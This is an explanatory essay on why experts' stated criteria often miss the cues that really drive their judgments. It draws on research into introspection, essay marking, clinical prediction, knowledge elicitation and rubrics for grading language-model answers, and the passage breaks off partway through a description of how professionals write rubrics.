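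This is a good reply to the claim that an unconscious preference for the right-hand side drove the choice. But the shopper's explanation omits the part of her rule that decided which pair she chose, which is that a tie goes to the later pair. Someone who wrote down her stated criteria would record "quality" and couldn't predict her choice from it. Position is a cue she used, because rearranging the stockings would change her choice, even if she was fully aware of every comparison she made. The experiment was also a hard test of self-knowledge, because the pairs didn't differ in quality, so any reason that cited a difference had to be wrong.

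*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused knowing one's own decision process with knowing what caused it. Sher and Winkielman (2014), however, think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. Later evidence counts against the claim that people know no more about their reasons than a stranger does. Newell and Shanks cite several studies in which people explained their own responses better than observers could, and Morris and colleagues found the same for choices between homes and between films. Nisbett and Wilson's weaker claim, that people *can* give a plausible reason that played no part in the judgment, has held up much better.

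### Defending a choice one didn't make

In experiments on choice blindness, people give reasons for choices they did not make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason, but on a few trials they used sleight of hand to give people the other photograph. Most of the time people didn't notice, and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned things that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

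Earrings on the rejected face can't have been the reason for choosing the other one. Yet the people who gave such reasons were apparently sincere, and may have accurately described what they liked about the photograph in front of them. They took the verdict to be their own and found features to fit it.

These were quick choices between strangers' faces, with nothing at stake. A surgeon would presumably notice if someone handed her a colleague's treatment plan and asked her to defend it as her own. The experiment also doesn't measure how often people invent reasons for choices they did make, since people have actual reasons for most of those. It does show that a fluent, specific explanation is poor evidence that the feature it mentions influenced the choice.

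### Marking an essay and then consulting the criteria

Friedländer thought that connoisseurs name the painter first and look for details afterwards. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, observed something similar among university lecturers. They asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while each marked two pieces of coursework. The lecturers formed an impression of the whole piece, placed it in a grade band, and in many cases only then turned to the written assessment criteria. None of the 12 scored each criterion and added up the results.

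After reading an essay, one lecturer said, "I've been thinking all the way through that it was a 2:1", the second-highest grade band. The lecturer then opened the department's grid to check whether the essay might deserve a first. Another settled on a C and read off phrases from the criteria to support it. Four of the 12 lecturers had no written criteria to hand, and two more had them but didn't use them to decide the grade. Only one looked over the criteria before starting.

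Two-thirds of the lecturers also compared the work with other students' work, although the official approach is to judge each student against published standards. Asking them to mark two pieces in a row may have encouraged this. Bloxham and colleagues think that forming an overall judgment and refining it with the criteria may be the only way to mark complex work.

Twelve volunteers, mostly from education and the humanities, can't show how common the practice is. Thinking aloud also reveals only what people say. An experienced marker could apply criteria she knows by heart without mentioning them, and her "overall impression" might already reflect them.

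### The halo effect

The lecturers had to give each piece only one mark, but some universities require a mark for every criterion. Bloxham and colleagues cite research by Grainger, Purnell and Zipf, who found that staff settled on an overall judgment and then gave each criterion a mark to match. This makes the separate marks look like the basis for a grade that was decided before them.

Markers need not do this deliberately. In the halo effect, a general impression of a person or a piece of work affects how people rate each separate quality. Nisbett and Wilson demonstrated it with filmed interviews of a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half the viewers saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and the other half saw him act rigid and distrustful. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found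 them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed a little between the films, but his accent was presumably the same in both.

The viewers denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, which seems to reverse cause and effect. An examiner could make the same mistake if a low opinion of an essay lowered the mark for structure and the examiner then sincerely told the student that poor structure had lowered the grade.

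A halo makes a set of scores look more informative than it is. Suppose an examiner's mark on each of $k$ criteria is typically off by $\sigma$, and that the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error of the average is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

If an examiner marks five criteria with a typical error of 5 marks on each, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel out and the average is typically off by about 2.2 marks. If one overall impression affects every mark, so that the errors correlate at 0.6, the average is typically off by about 4.1. If the examiner copies the overall grade into every box, the correlation $\rho$ is 1 and the typical error is 5, the same as with a single criterion.

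Scores on different criteria also rise and fall together because students who argue well often write clearly too, so a high correlation between the scores doesn't prove a halo effect. To detect one, a researcher has to change the overall impression while keeping the quality being scored the same, as Norman and colleagues did when they swapped the histories. Even a model grader that receives one criterion at a time, like Rao and Callison-Burch's, reads the whole answer each time, so a general impression could still influence each verdict.

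### Rationalisation or late recollection?

A reason given after the verdict may still be true. Broker A explained only afterwards why a high dividend sometimes put him off. He may have been recalling how the cue he named had influenced his ratings, or he may have been rationalising, with an explanation that he put together afterwards and that had not affected his ratings. The two would sound the same, and he might not know himself which he was doing.

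The most direct way to test a stated reason is to change the cue it names. Say a lecturer explains that an essay got 58 because of its careless referencing. A researcher could give her similar essays, some with the referencing corrected, and see whether the marks rise. If they don't, she was probably rationalising. The test works best with borderline essays, because an essay with other serious faults might get the same mark after the correction even if the referencing had counted against it.

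A researcher can also change the verdict and see whether the reason changes with it. In the experiments on faces, people's reasons followed whichever photograph they were holding. Swapping the histories had a similar effect on radiologists' findings. Both tests can come out positive for the same person. A radiologist might see thickening partly because she suspects bronchiolitis, and then become more confident of bronchiolitis because of the thickening. Her finding is then partly a reason for the diagnosis and partly a rationalisation of it.

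Comparing the person's explanation with strangers' guesses is less decisive. If the two match, she may have borrowed a common theory, or she may have used an obvious cue and known it. There is stronger evidence that she knows what she relies on if she names a cue that strangers would not have guessed and an experiment then confirms that it changes her verdicts.

A wrong answer may also come from a badly timed or badly chosen question. Newell and Shanks recommend asking as soon as possible after the decision, asking about information that was relevant to it, showing people again what they saw when they decided, and making sure they don't shape their answers to please or to look sensible. An interview in which an expert explains a verdict months later meets few of these conditions.

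Criteria that a marker consults late can still affect the grade. The lecturer who opened the grid to see whether a 2:1 essay deserved a first was apparently willing to change the grade. If such checks sometimes change a mark, markers are using the written criteria as cues, even though they formed an impression first. Bloxham and colleagues don't report how often a check changed a mark. A university could find out by having its markers record a provisional grade before they open the criteria and counting how many grades change.

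## Unstated cues as knowledge and as bias

Cues that experts use but don't state can reflect knowledge or bias. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe a case of each. Nurses in neonatal intensive care units could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Experienced baseball scouts also had strong feelings about players, but gave too much weight to how a player looked. A list of stated criteria might have left out the cues in both cases. Adding them would have helped the nurses' trainees but made later scouts worse at judging players.

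An unstated cue can be valid, like the nurses' cues. It can be irrelevant and add only random error, as when an examiner's marks depend slightly on the typeface. It can also be prejudicial, consistently biasing verdicts for or against certain people or kinds of work. A mismatch between what experts say and what they do could reflect any of the three.

### A model that beats the person it copies

The case for explicit rules goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 comparisons of experts with simple statistical formulas and found the formulas more accurate in almost every one. Kahneman and Klein cite a later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the experts in 8, and there was little difference in the rest.

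Building such a formula normally requires records of how earlier cases turned out. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula built without those records could improve on an expert. He used the ratings that Ganzach later reanalysed, in which 29 clinicians had judged how psychotic 861 patients were. For each clinician, Goldberg used policy capturing to fit weights to the 11 questionnaire scores. He then used the weights to rate the patients, and compared these ratings and the clinicians' own with each patient's recorded diagnosis, psychotic or neurotic.

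The model was more accurate than the clinician in 25 of the 29 comparisons when Goldberg fitted and tested it on the same patients. When he fitted the weights to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the model was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

A copy can beat the original because people are inconsistent. A clinician who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on Tuesday than on Monday, whereas the model applies the clinician's usual weights every time. In the notation of the lens model, the model's correlation with the truth is $G R_e$, so its advantage over the clinician is

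$$\Delta = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term is the accuracy the model gains by never departing from the weights, and the second is the accuracy it loses by leaving out anything valid that the clinician did beyond adding up weighted scores. With Goldberg's averages ($G$ = 0.68, $R_e$ = 0.46, $R_s$ = 0.77, $C$ = 0.08), the gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.045. The clinicians knew something that the weights missed, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than this knowledge raised it. Since they saw only the 11 scores, the knowledge must have been about how to combine them, so the study provides no evidence about cues missing from the list.

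Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient, which cancels out much of the inconsistency. The averaged ratings beat the typical model, and modelling them brought no improvement, as one would expect if inconsistency was the problem.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) made the result look less flattering to the clinicians. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had tried choosing the weights at random, while making sure each score counted in the right direction.

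| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Random weights, on average | 0.30 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Weights fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The clinicians' own weights were hardly better than random ones. Changing the weights in a weighted sum often changes the result little. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated cues on the same scale, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.8, even though each gives more weight to a different cue. The clinicians' main contribution was knowing whether each score should raise or lower the prediction.

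The diagnoses Goldberg used as the outcome were themselves clinical opinions, although the people who made them had more information. He marked only three of the seven groups of patients as "uncontaminated", presumably because the questionnaire had played no part in their diagnosis. The typical model did better than the typical clinician in two of those groups and worse in the third.

The effect is also small for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined results from 52 tasks and found that replacing judges with models of themselves raised the correlation with the truth by 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, a gain not clearly different from zero.

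A model of a judge also keeps the judge's biases. Goldberg quotes a warning that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it. If a loan officer is harder on women, a model of that officer could repeat that bias in every decision. Kahneman and Klein say that formulas have made lending fairer as well as faster and cheaper, but those formulas replaced the officers' impressions with objective data about the borrower.

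### The pathologists who saw the right features

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study provides a different argument for rules. Pathologists' ratings of Hodgkin's disease bore almost no relation to survival, but Dawes reports that nine features the pathologists had themselves recorded from each slide did predict survival when combined in a regression. The pathologists had therefore seen relevant information and failed to use it properly in their overall ratings.

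Severity differs from survival, since a patient's age or treatment also affects how long she lives. But those influences would have weakened the predictions from the nine features too.

The pathologists' problem was different from the one Goldberg studied, although writers often group the two results. Kaufmann and Wittmann calculate that a model of the pathologists' ratings would have done no better than the pathologists (a change of −0.01). Being more consistent would not have helped them, because the weights they gave the features had almost nothing to do with survival. The successful formula took its weights from the patients' survival times. Nobody could have found the right weights without such outcome data, which Goldberg's remedy does not require.

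### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied how people such as fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly didn't. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which something about the situation brings back what the expert has learned from earlier ones. They conclude that it develops only under two conditions:

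- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues. Someone must be able to specify these cues in principle, even if the expert can't.
- The expert has had a good chance to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Weather forecasters meet both conditions when they predict rain. According to Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, changes in air pressure and wind reliably signal the coming weather, and forecasters find out within a day whether they were right. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

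Clinical psychologists judge human behaviour, which depends on many hidden factors, and they may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition they diagnosed. Larrick and Feiler report that psychologists are only slightly better than novices at diagnosis. In the data Goldberg used, the experienced staff were no more accurate than the trainees.

The conditions apply to tasks more than to whole professions. Weather forecasters, for example, predict hail less successfully than temperature and rain. The conditions also make skill possible without guaranteeing it. Kahneman and Klein say that baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet the players' looks still swayed them. So a particular unstated cue may be a bias even in a favourable profession.

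Experts also can't reliably tell which of their hunches to trust. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity, but he remained just as confident about each new case.

Some statistical evidence suggests that experts use valid cues missing from researchers' lists. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 259 tasks. $C$, the correlation between the part of the judgments and the part of the truth that the listed cues leave unexplained, averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It was also higher when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when researchers supplied them (0.03). Valid ways of combining the listed cues would also raise $C$, but they don't obviously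 explain why it was higher when judges found or assessed the cues themselves. Even so, models of the judges were more accurate on average than the judges, including when the judges were experts.

Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, goes further, arguing that good medicine depends on knowledge doctors can gain only through experience. He borrows an example from Meehl and William Grove, in which a formula predicts that a horse will win today's race, but a regular at the track knows that the horse broke its leg this morning. No list of criteria can cover every such fact. This is a good reason to let experts overrule a formula, but only for facts as decisive as a broken leg. If they overrule it whenever a case feels unusual, they bring back the inconsistency that the formula removed.

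### Naming, coding and combining cues

Experts can name the cues that matter to a judgment, code them (record how far each is present in a case), or combine them into a verdict. Dawes argues that people are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. In Einhorn's study, the features that pathologists coded predicted survival, but their overall ratings did not. Evidence that experts notice the right cues therefore doesn't show that their overall verdicts are sound.

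Luchins describes a hospital where trainee doctors were sending 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, many of them unnecessarily. Researchers planned to give the trainees a card listing seven findings, to use with a pocket calculator. The trainees' decisions improved after they heard about the cards but before they received them, and stayed better after the researchers took the cards away. The trainees had apparently learned which cues to look at and didn't need the formula. Luchins treats this as support for clinical judgment, but it supports explicit lists just as well, because the trainees improved only after someone had told them what to look for.

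Coding a cue can take as much expertise as naming it. The success of Einhorn's nine features doesn't show that a novice could have recorded them from the same slides. In a rubric for AI answers, an expert usually names the cues, a model grader codes them, and the resulting scores are added. Studies like Einhorn's support adding the scores but can't show whether the grader codes as well as an expert would.

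Dawes says weighted sums work well when a higher value of a cue always points the same way, whatever the other cues are. Broker A's use of dividend yield did not meet this condition, because a high yield put him off a company only when its profit margins were rising.

An overall verdict can also contain information that the separate ratings miss. *Making decisions from an interview* (2000) compared interviewers' overall judgments with a mechanical combination of their ratings on separate qualities. The mechanical combination was more accurate, but using both was more accurate still. This suggests collecting the overall verdict as one more cue and weighting it by how well it predicts outcomes.

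### Testing an unstated cue

To find out whether an unstated cue is knowledge or bias, a researcher can take three steps:

1. Identify the cue precisely enough for someone else to record it.
2. Vary it alone, and see whether the expert's verdict changes.
3. Check whether it predicts an outcome that the expert did not determine, among cases that the stated criteria rate alike.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a radiologist responds to a faint asymmetry in breast scans. The researcher digitally adds the asymmetry to some scans and removes it from others, and the radiologist's suspicion of cancer rises and falls with it, which shows that the radiologist uses the cue. The researcher then finds 400 earlier scans that look equally worrying by the radiologist's stated criteria, half of them with the asymmetry. If 30 of the 200 patients with the asymmetry turn out to have cancer, compared with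 10 of the 200 without it, the cue is valid and belongs among the stated criteria. If about 20 patients in each half have cancer, the cue is useless. Using it is also unfair if the asymmetry is more common in one group of patients, who then undergo needless biopsies.

Changing one cue without changing others can be difficult. To test whether length itself sways lawyers, for instance, a researcher must lengthen an answer without improving its content. The second step can show only that length sways lawyers, so the third is needed to show whether longer answers serve clients better.

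The outcome must be independent of the expert's judgment because experts can make their own predictions come true. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Larrick and Feiler describe a subtler version, in which managers see how the people they hired perform but never find out about those they rejected. The radiologist's cue would have the same problem if only the scans that worried her led to a biopsy. Cancers in the other patients would go uncounted, and the asymmetry would look like a more valid cue than it is.

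A cue can pass all three steps and still be wrong to use. Even if an applicant's race predicted loan defaults in some set of records, a lender should not consider it.

### When there is no outcome to check

Many of the judgments for which people most want expert help, such as the quality of an essay or a legal argument, have no independent outcome to check them against. Sometimes changing a single cue is enough to show bias, as when referees judged an identical manuscript more kindly under a famous name.

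Researchers can also test experts on related questions that do have answers. The *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes calibration, a measure that compares experts' estimates with measured results. If an expert gives ranges she is 90% sure of, about nine in ten should contain the true value. This method tests the expert rather than any particular cue, and an expert who does well on the test questions may still lack skill on the question of interest.

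Another option is to combine several experts' opinions, as Goldberg did with his 29 clinicians. This reduces errors peculiar to one expert but not a prejudice they all share, and their agreement may make that prejudice look like knowledge.

When a cue's value depends partly on what people want, they can at least separate what they want from the facts. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974 over whether the police should switch to hollow-point bullets. Each side had its own ballistics experts, and they had been arguing about particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that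 stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council accepted it. No outcome showed that equal weights were right, but the choice of weights had a limited effect, because any sensible weighting would have picked one of the eight bullets that were not clearly worse than some other bullet.

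## Methods for drawing out unstated cues

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to tasks such as diagnosing an infection. They usually got the rules by interviewing the specialist. The interviews were slow and the rules had gaps, which programmers called the knowledge-acquisition problem.

Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky (1980) asked a plant pathologist for rules to tell 15 soybean diseases apart, and had a program derive its own rules from 290 plants whose diseases were known. On 340 other plants, the pathologist's rules ranked the right disease first about 72% of the time, compared with about 98% for the program's rules. Both sets of rules used the same descriptions of the plants, so the pathologist knew which features to record but was less good at stating which combinations of them pointed to which disease.

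Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, suggests that one reason for such gaps is that practice makes much of an expert's skill automatic, and the expert may then be unable to express it in terms an interviewer can use. Bolger also warns engineers against copying everything an expert does. In one experiment, soil judges consulted features that had no bearing on the distinction they were trying to make, even though they could have learned of their mistakes from laboratory tests. Those features may matter in other soil tasks, so the judges may have been ruling out alternatives or following a habit. A skilled interviewer would have recorded these features as cues in either case.

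### Asking during the work

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon worked out in the 1980s how to collect reports of what people are thinking as they think it. The procedure is simple:

1. Give the expert a real case and ask her to say whatever passes through her mind as she works on it.
2. If she falls silent, remind her to keep talking, but don't ask her why she did something.
3. Transcribe the recording and mark each cue she mentions and when she mentions it.

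Ericsson and Simon ruled out "why" questions because having to explain a decision may make a person consider things she would otherwise have ignored, which can change the decision. Thinking aloud can capture whatever an expert attends to, in the order she attends to it, but not the cues she responds to without attending to them. If a radiologist glances at a scan and says "that's a tumour", the recording contains her verdict but none of the cues that led to it.

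Talking can also interfere with urgent work. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019), a review of such methods, suggests that staff who revive newborn babies should think aloud only in simulations, or comment on a video afterwards. In one study it describes, staff wore eye-tracking glasses while thinking aloud during a simulation, and what they said they were attending to matched what they were looking at.

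### Asking about a remembered case

Gary Klein and two colleagues published the critical decision method in 1989 for experts whom nobody can easily interrupt, such as fire commanders. The interviewer asks about one incident the expert remembers, and never asks for general rules. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used it to find out how 19 nurses recognise necrotising enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of a newborn's bowel. Each interview lasted between an hour and a half and two hours:

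1. The nurse recalled a baby she had correctly suspected of having the disease.
2. She and the interviewer drew a timeline and marked each point at which her assessment had changed.
3. The interviewer went back over these points, asking what she had thought and suspected at each.
4. The interviewer then asked for a false alarm, and for a case that she had missed or mistaken for something else.

The last step partly guards against hindsight, because a sign that nurses remember from their successes may have been just as common in their false alarms.

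Textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late. Militello used 117 changes of assessment in the nurses' accounts to build a more useful scheme. One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, made an experienced nurse mildly suspicious. If at least two of them came with signs of infection, such as a change in the baby's colour or activity, she would usually alert a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, required immediate help. Nearly all of these signs could have a harmless cause on their own, so a list that gave each one a fixed weight would miss much of what the nurses knew.

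The five less experienced nurses used much the same strategies as the 14 experts. Militello suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn them. The study did not test the scheme on other babies, so it shows how nurses say they recognise the disease but not how accurately the scheme would detect it.

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the same method with nurses who had spotted early sepsis, the kind of infection in Kahneman and Klein's example. According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, 36% of the cues the nurses had used in correct diagnoses appeared in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. These cues included "sick eyes", poor muscle tone and swelling. The nurses could name them once an interviewer took them through a particular baby's case, so most of this was knowledge they had not yet put into words.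 The figure covers only correct diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many healthy babies also had "sick eyes".

### How much does prompting recover?

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a study in which researchers filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers then interviewed these surgeons and three others about the operation, and drew up a master list of 46 steps.

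| Kind of step | Steps on the master list | Average number omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 |
| Actions | 27 | 14 |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 |

The surgeons explained *how* to carry out only 3.6 of the 27 actions. In the interviews, they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 after prompting.

Prompting clearly helped, but the average surgeon still left out a third of the list, which is a good reason to interview several experts. A surgeon may have left out a step because she thinks it unnecessary and doesn't take it, or because it seemed too obvious to mention, so some omissions may not be failures of memory or insight. With only three teachers, the percentages are imprecise.

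Students seem to benefit from this kind of interview. The review of newborn resuscitation cites a meta-analysis in which training based on such methods had a large advantage of about 0.87 standard deviations. It also reports that most studies describe their methods too vaguely to be repeated.

### Comparing cases and inducing rules

Some experts who struggle to say what they look for can easily say why they prefer one case to another. An interviewer can take advantage of this:

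1. Find two cases that look alike by the stated criteria but received different verdicts.
2. Ask the expert what separates them.
3. Add the answer to the list, and look for another pair that the longer list still can't explain.

Asking an expert how two cases differ can reveal cues that are visible but that the expert would never think to mention in the abstract, like the shape Heimer Carlson circled in pictures of chicks. But asking this presupposes that there is a difference worth naming. People who will explain why they chose a photograph they had actually rejected could presumably also invent a difference between two essays. The interviewer should therefore change the named feature in a new case and see whether the expert's verdict changes.

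Rule induction, the method behind the successful soybean rules, infers rules from an expert's decisions without asking for her reasons. In a common version, someone records the features of many cases the expert has already decided. A program finds the feature that best separates her yeses from her noes, splits the cases by it, and then looks for the best feature within each group. For a loan officer, the result might be "refuse if the applicant has missed a payment, unless the loan is small and the applicant has savings".

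Like policy capturing, induction can reveal a cue that the expert would deny using, but only if somebody recorded that cue. Language models have eased this limitation for written work because they can read the texts and propose features themselves. Researchers now use them to search large datasets for criteria.

The other danger is basing a rule on too few cases. Bolger repeats an example from Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson about Bucky Dent, an ordinary baseball player who had one outstanding World Series. His team later made him its manager, believing he "could come through when it mattered", and did very badly under him. A program given enough features and too few cases will make the same kind of mistake, so its rules need testing on cases that were not used to derive them.

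### Criteria that change during grading

People who grade language model outputs often start with a list of criteria and then change it. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*. Their users discovered what they wanted partly by seeing outputs they didn't like.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) introduces Attune, a tool that builds scoring rules from examples. It looks for criteria that outputs with the same score share and that distinguish them from outputs with other scores. This is similar to the method of contrasting pairs, but the rules together must account for every output. The rules get more complicated as the outputs become more varied, because criteria interact and exceptions accumulate.

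Revised criteria aren't always better. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who assessed chatbots' answers over several rounds. Over the first two, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but the new cue they picked up was a poor one, since they tended to trust an answer for having many sources rather than genuine or relevant ones. When criteria drift, the same person also grades early and late outputs by different standards, so anyone who wants comparable scores has to regrade the early ones.

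### Learning a rubric from comments in the margin

Many experts never write a rubric but have left years of comments on other people's drafts. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tested whether a language model could turn such comments into reusable criteria. Their method works as follows:

1. A model reads a set of drafts with the expert's comments and writes a first rubric. Each criterion says when to comment, what to say and in how much detail, and where the criterion stops applying, and gives examples.
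2. A model with the rubric sees a passage on which the expert commented, and predicts the comment. It also reports which criteria it used.
3. A second model compares the prediction with the real comment and scores it from 0 to 10, according to whether it raises the same concern at the same level of detail.
4. Another model uses the mismatches to add, split, clarify or delete criteria. The cycle runs ten times.

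The researchers used one set of drafts to choose the best version of the rubric and another to test it. The table gives the average scores for four of their nine tasks and for all nine together.

| Task | Where the comments came from | No rubric | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | A human reviewer | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays | People | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
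| Medical conversations | An existing rubric | 6.62 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Cybersecurity reports | An existing rubric | 1.18 | 7.13 | 7.43 |
| Average of all nine | | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

The average score improved a lot, but mostly in tasks where the researchers had generated the comments from an existing rubric, so the method was recovering criteria that had already been written down. In the two tasks with human comments, the refined rubric added only 0.42 and 0.73 points, and the scores for research proposals varied by roughly that much from one run to the next. The evidence that a model can extract an expert's unwritten criteria is therefore modest, and much weaker than the evidence that it can reconstruct written ones.

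The rubric for research proposals became more specific and grew from five criteria to nine. The new criteria included complaints about literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. In the six technical fields, models also used the rubrics to revise poor drafts. After three rounds, drafts revised with the refined rubric gained an average of 4.30 items on the official rubric, compared with 3.41 for drafts revised without one.

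Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that a model did the scoring and that they told the predicting model which passages to comment on. They therefore did not test whether the model could use the rubrics to find the passages that would bother the expert. Experts also choose what to write in the margin. A reviewer who goes easier on applicants from famous universities is unlikely to write that there, and a rubric learned from the comments would leave it out.

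### Inspectors who shared a written code

Restaurant inspectors have a detailed list of rules. The US Food and Drug Administration's model food code is nearly 800 pages long. Yet two inspectors in Seattle who watched the same restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs disagreed about whether it broke the rules.

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial of peer review among food inspectors at a county health department. Half of the inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. They scored violations separately and then discussed where they differed. According to slides published by AFDO (2020), an association of food and drug officials, each pair worked outside both inspectors' usual areas and took turns leading the inspection. The department used the disagreements to find the most confusing parts of the code, and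 covered them in weekly training sessions and written guidance.

The inspectors disagreed about 60% of the time when looking at identical conditions. Ho attributes this to differences in how they judged risks and applied the code to particular circumstances. Across more than 28,000 solo inspections, inspectors in the trial programme recorded 17% to 19% more violations than those in the control group. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anyone, so the trial group also became more consistent.

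The visits revealed habits as well as interpretations. Ray Solis, an inspector with 18 years' experience, always asked delicatessen managers whether they could take their meat slicer apart, because a slicer can look clean outside and be filthy inside. Three colleagues said they had learned from him. An interviewer might never have thought to ask about slicers, but anyone who spent a day with Solis would see him ask managers about them.

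The trial measured citations and consistency, not accuracy, so inspectors could have become equally strict about things that make nobody ill. It is also hard to separate the effect of the joint visits from that of the training and guidance that followed from them.

### Testing whether a list works

Nobody could have seen by reading the soybean specialist's rules that they would fail so often. Their weakness became visible only when someone applied them to new plants. Any elicited list can go through a similar reproduction test:

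1. Give the list to people who understand its terms but have not learned the job from the expert.
2. Have them judge new cases that played no part in writing the list.
3. Have the expert judge the same cases separately, and then again some weeks later.
4. Compare the readers' verdicts with the expert's, and with those of similar people who had no list.
5. Go through the disagreements with the expert one at a time.

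Suppose a foundation asks its best reviewer how she shortlists grant applications, and writes down her criteria. She then judges 100 new applications and shortlists 40. A newcomer with the list agrees with her on 80 of the 100. That sounds good, but a newcomer who rejected everything would have agreed with her on 60, and one who used common sense and no list agreed on 65. When the reviewer judged the applications again a month later, she agreed with her own earlier verdicts on 90. If her agreement with herself is a rough ceiling, the share of the possible improvement that the list delivered is

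$$\frac{80 - 65}{90 - 65} = 0.6$$

In 8 of the 20 disagreements, the newcomer had shortlisted an application that the reviewer rejected because the applicants had no access to the data they needed. She had never mentioned this criterion, so it goes on the list. In 5, the newcomer had misunderstood what she meant by a "realistic" budget, so that criterion needs a definition and examples. In 4, the reviewer looked again and changed her mind. Neither could explain the last 3, which may come from random error or from a cue that nobody has found yet.

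Correcting the 8 omissions and the 5 misunderstandings would raise agreement on these applications to 93%, but that isn't a valid test of the new list because the foundation fitted the list to these applications. The foundation needs to test the new list on another 100 applications. If agreement on those is 86%, the new list has probably helped, though with samples of this size a six-point difference could easily be luck.

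A high score shows that the list reproduces the reviewer's verdicts, including any that are unfair, and not that her criteria pick good projects.

The test needs an extra check when the reader is a language model, because a model may reach its verdict without relying much on the list. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench by keeping each answer the same and reversing the meaning of the criterion. A grader that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict, but the grader did so in only 16.8% of pairs in the test with Gemma and 32.2% in the test with LLaMA, two families of freely available models. Another model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand but may have missed some bad reversals. A foundation that used such a grader could find 80% agreement with its reviewer and attribute this to her criteria,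 even though the grader would have given most of the same verdicts without them.

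## Expert rubrics tested against whole judgments

A rubric can produce a wrong score because its author left out something that matters or because the grader misapplied a listed criterion. These errors need different fixes, a more complete rubric or a more careful grader, but researchers can't tell from the final score alone which error occurred, so they need other evidence.

### How professionals write and check a rubric

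Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe how 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions about finance and law for testing language models, with 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. The process went roughly like this:

1. A professional writes a question that clients or colleagues might really ask.
2. The same person lists 10 to 30 criteria for the answer. For each one, the author first picks one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight between −10 and 10.
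3. A second expert reviews and edits the work and sends the author comments.
4. Software checks that the criteria follow the project's rules.
5. At the end, an expert who did not write the task marks each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gives a reason.

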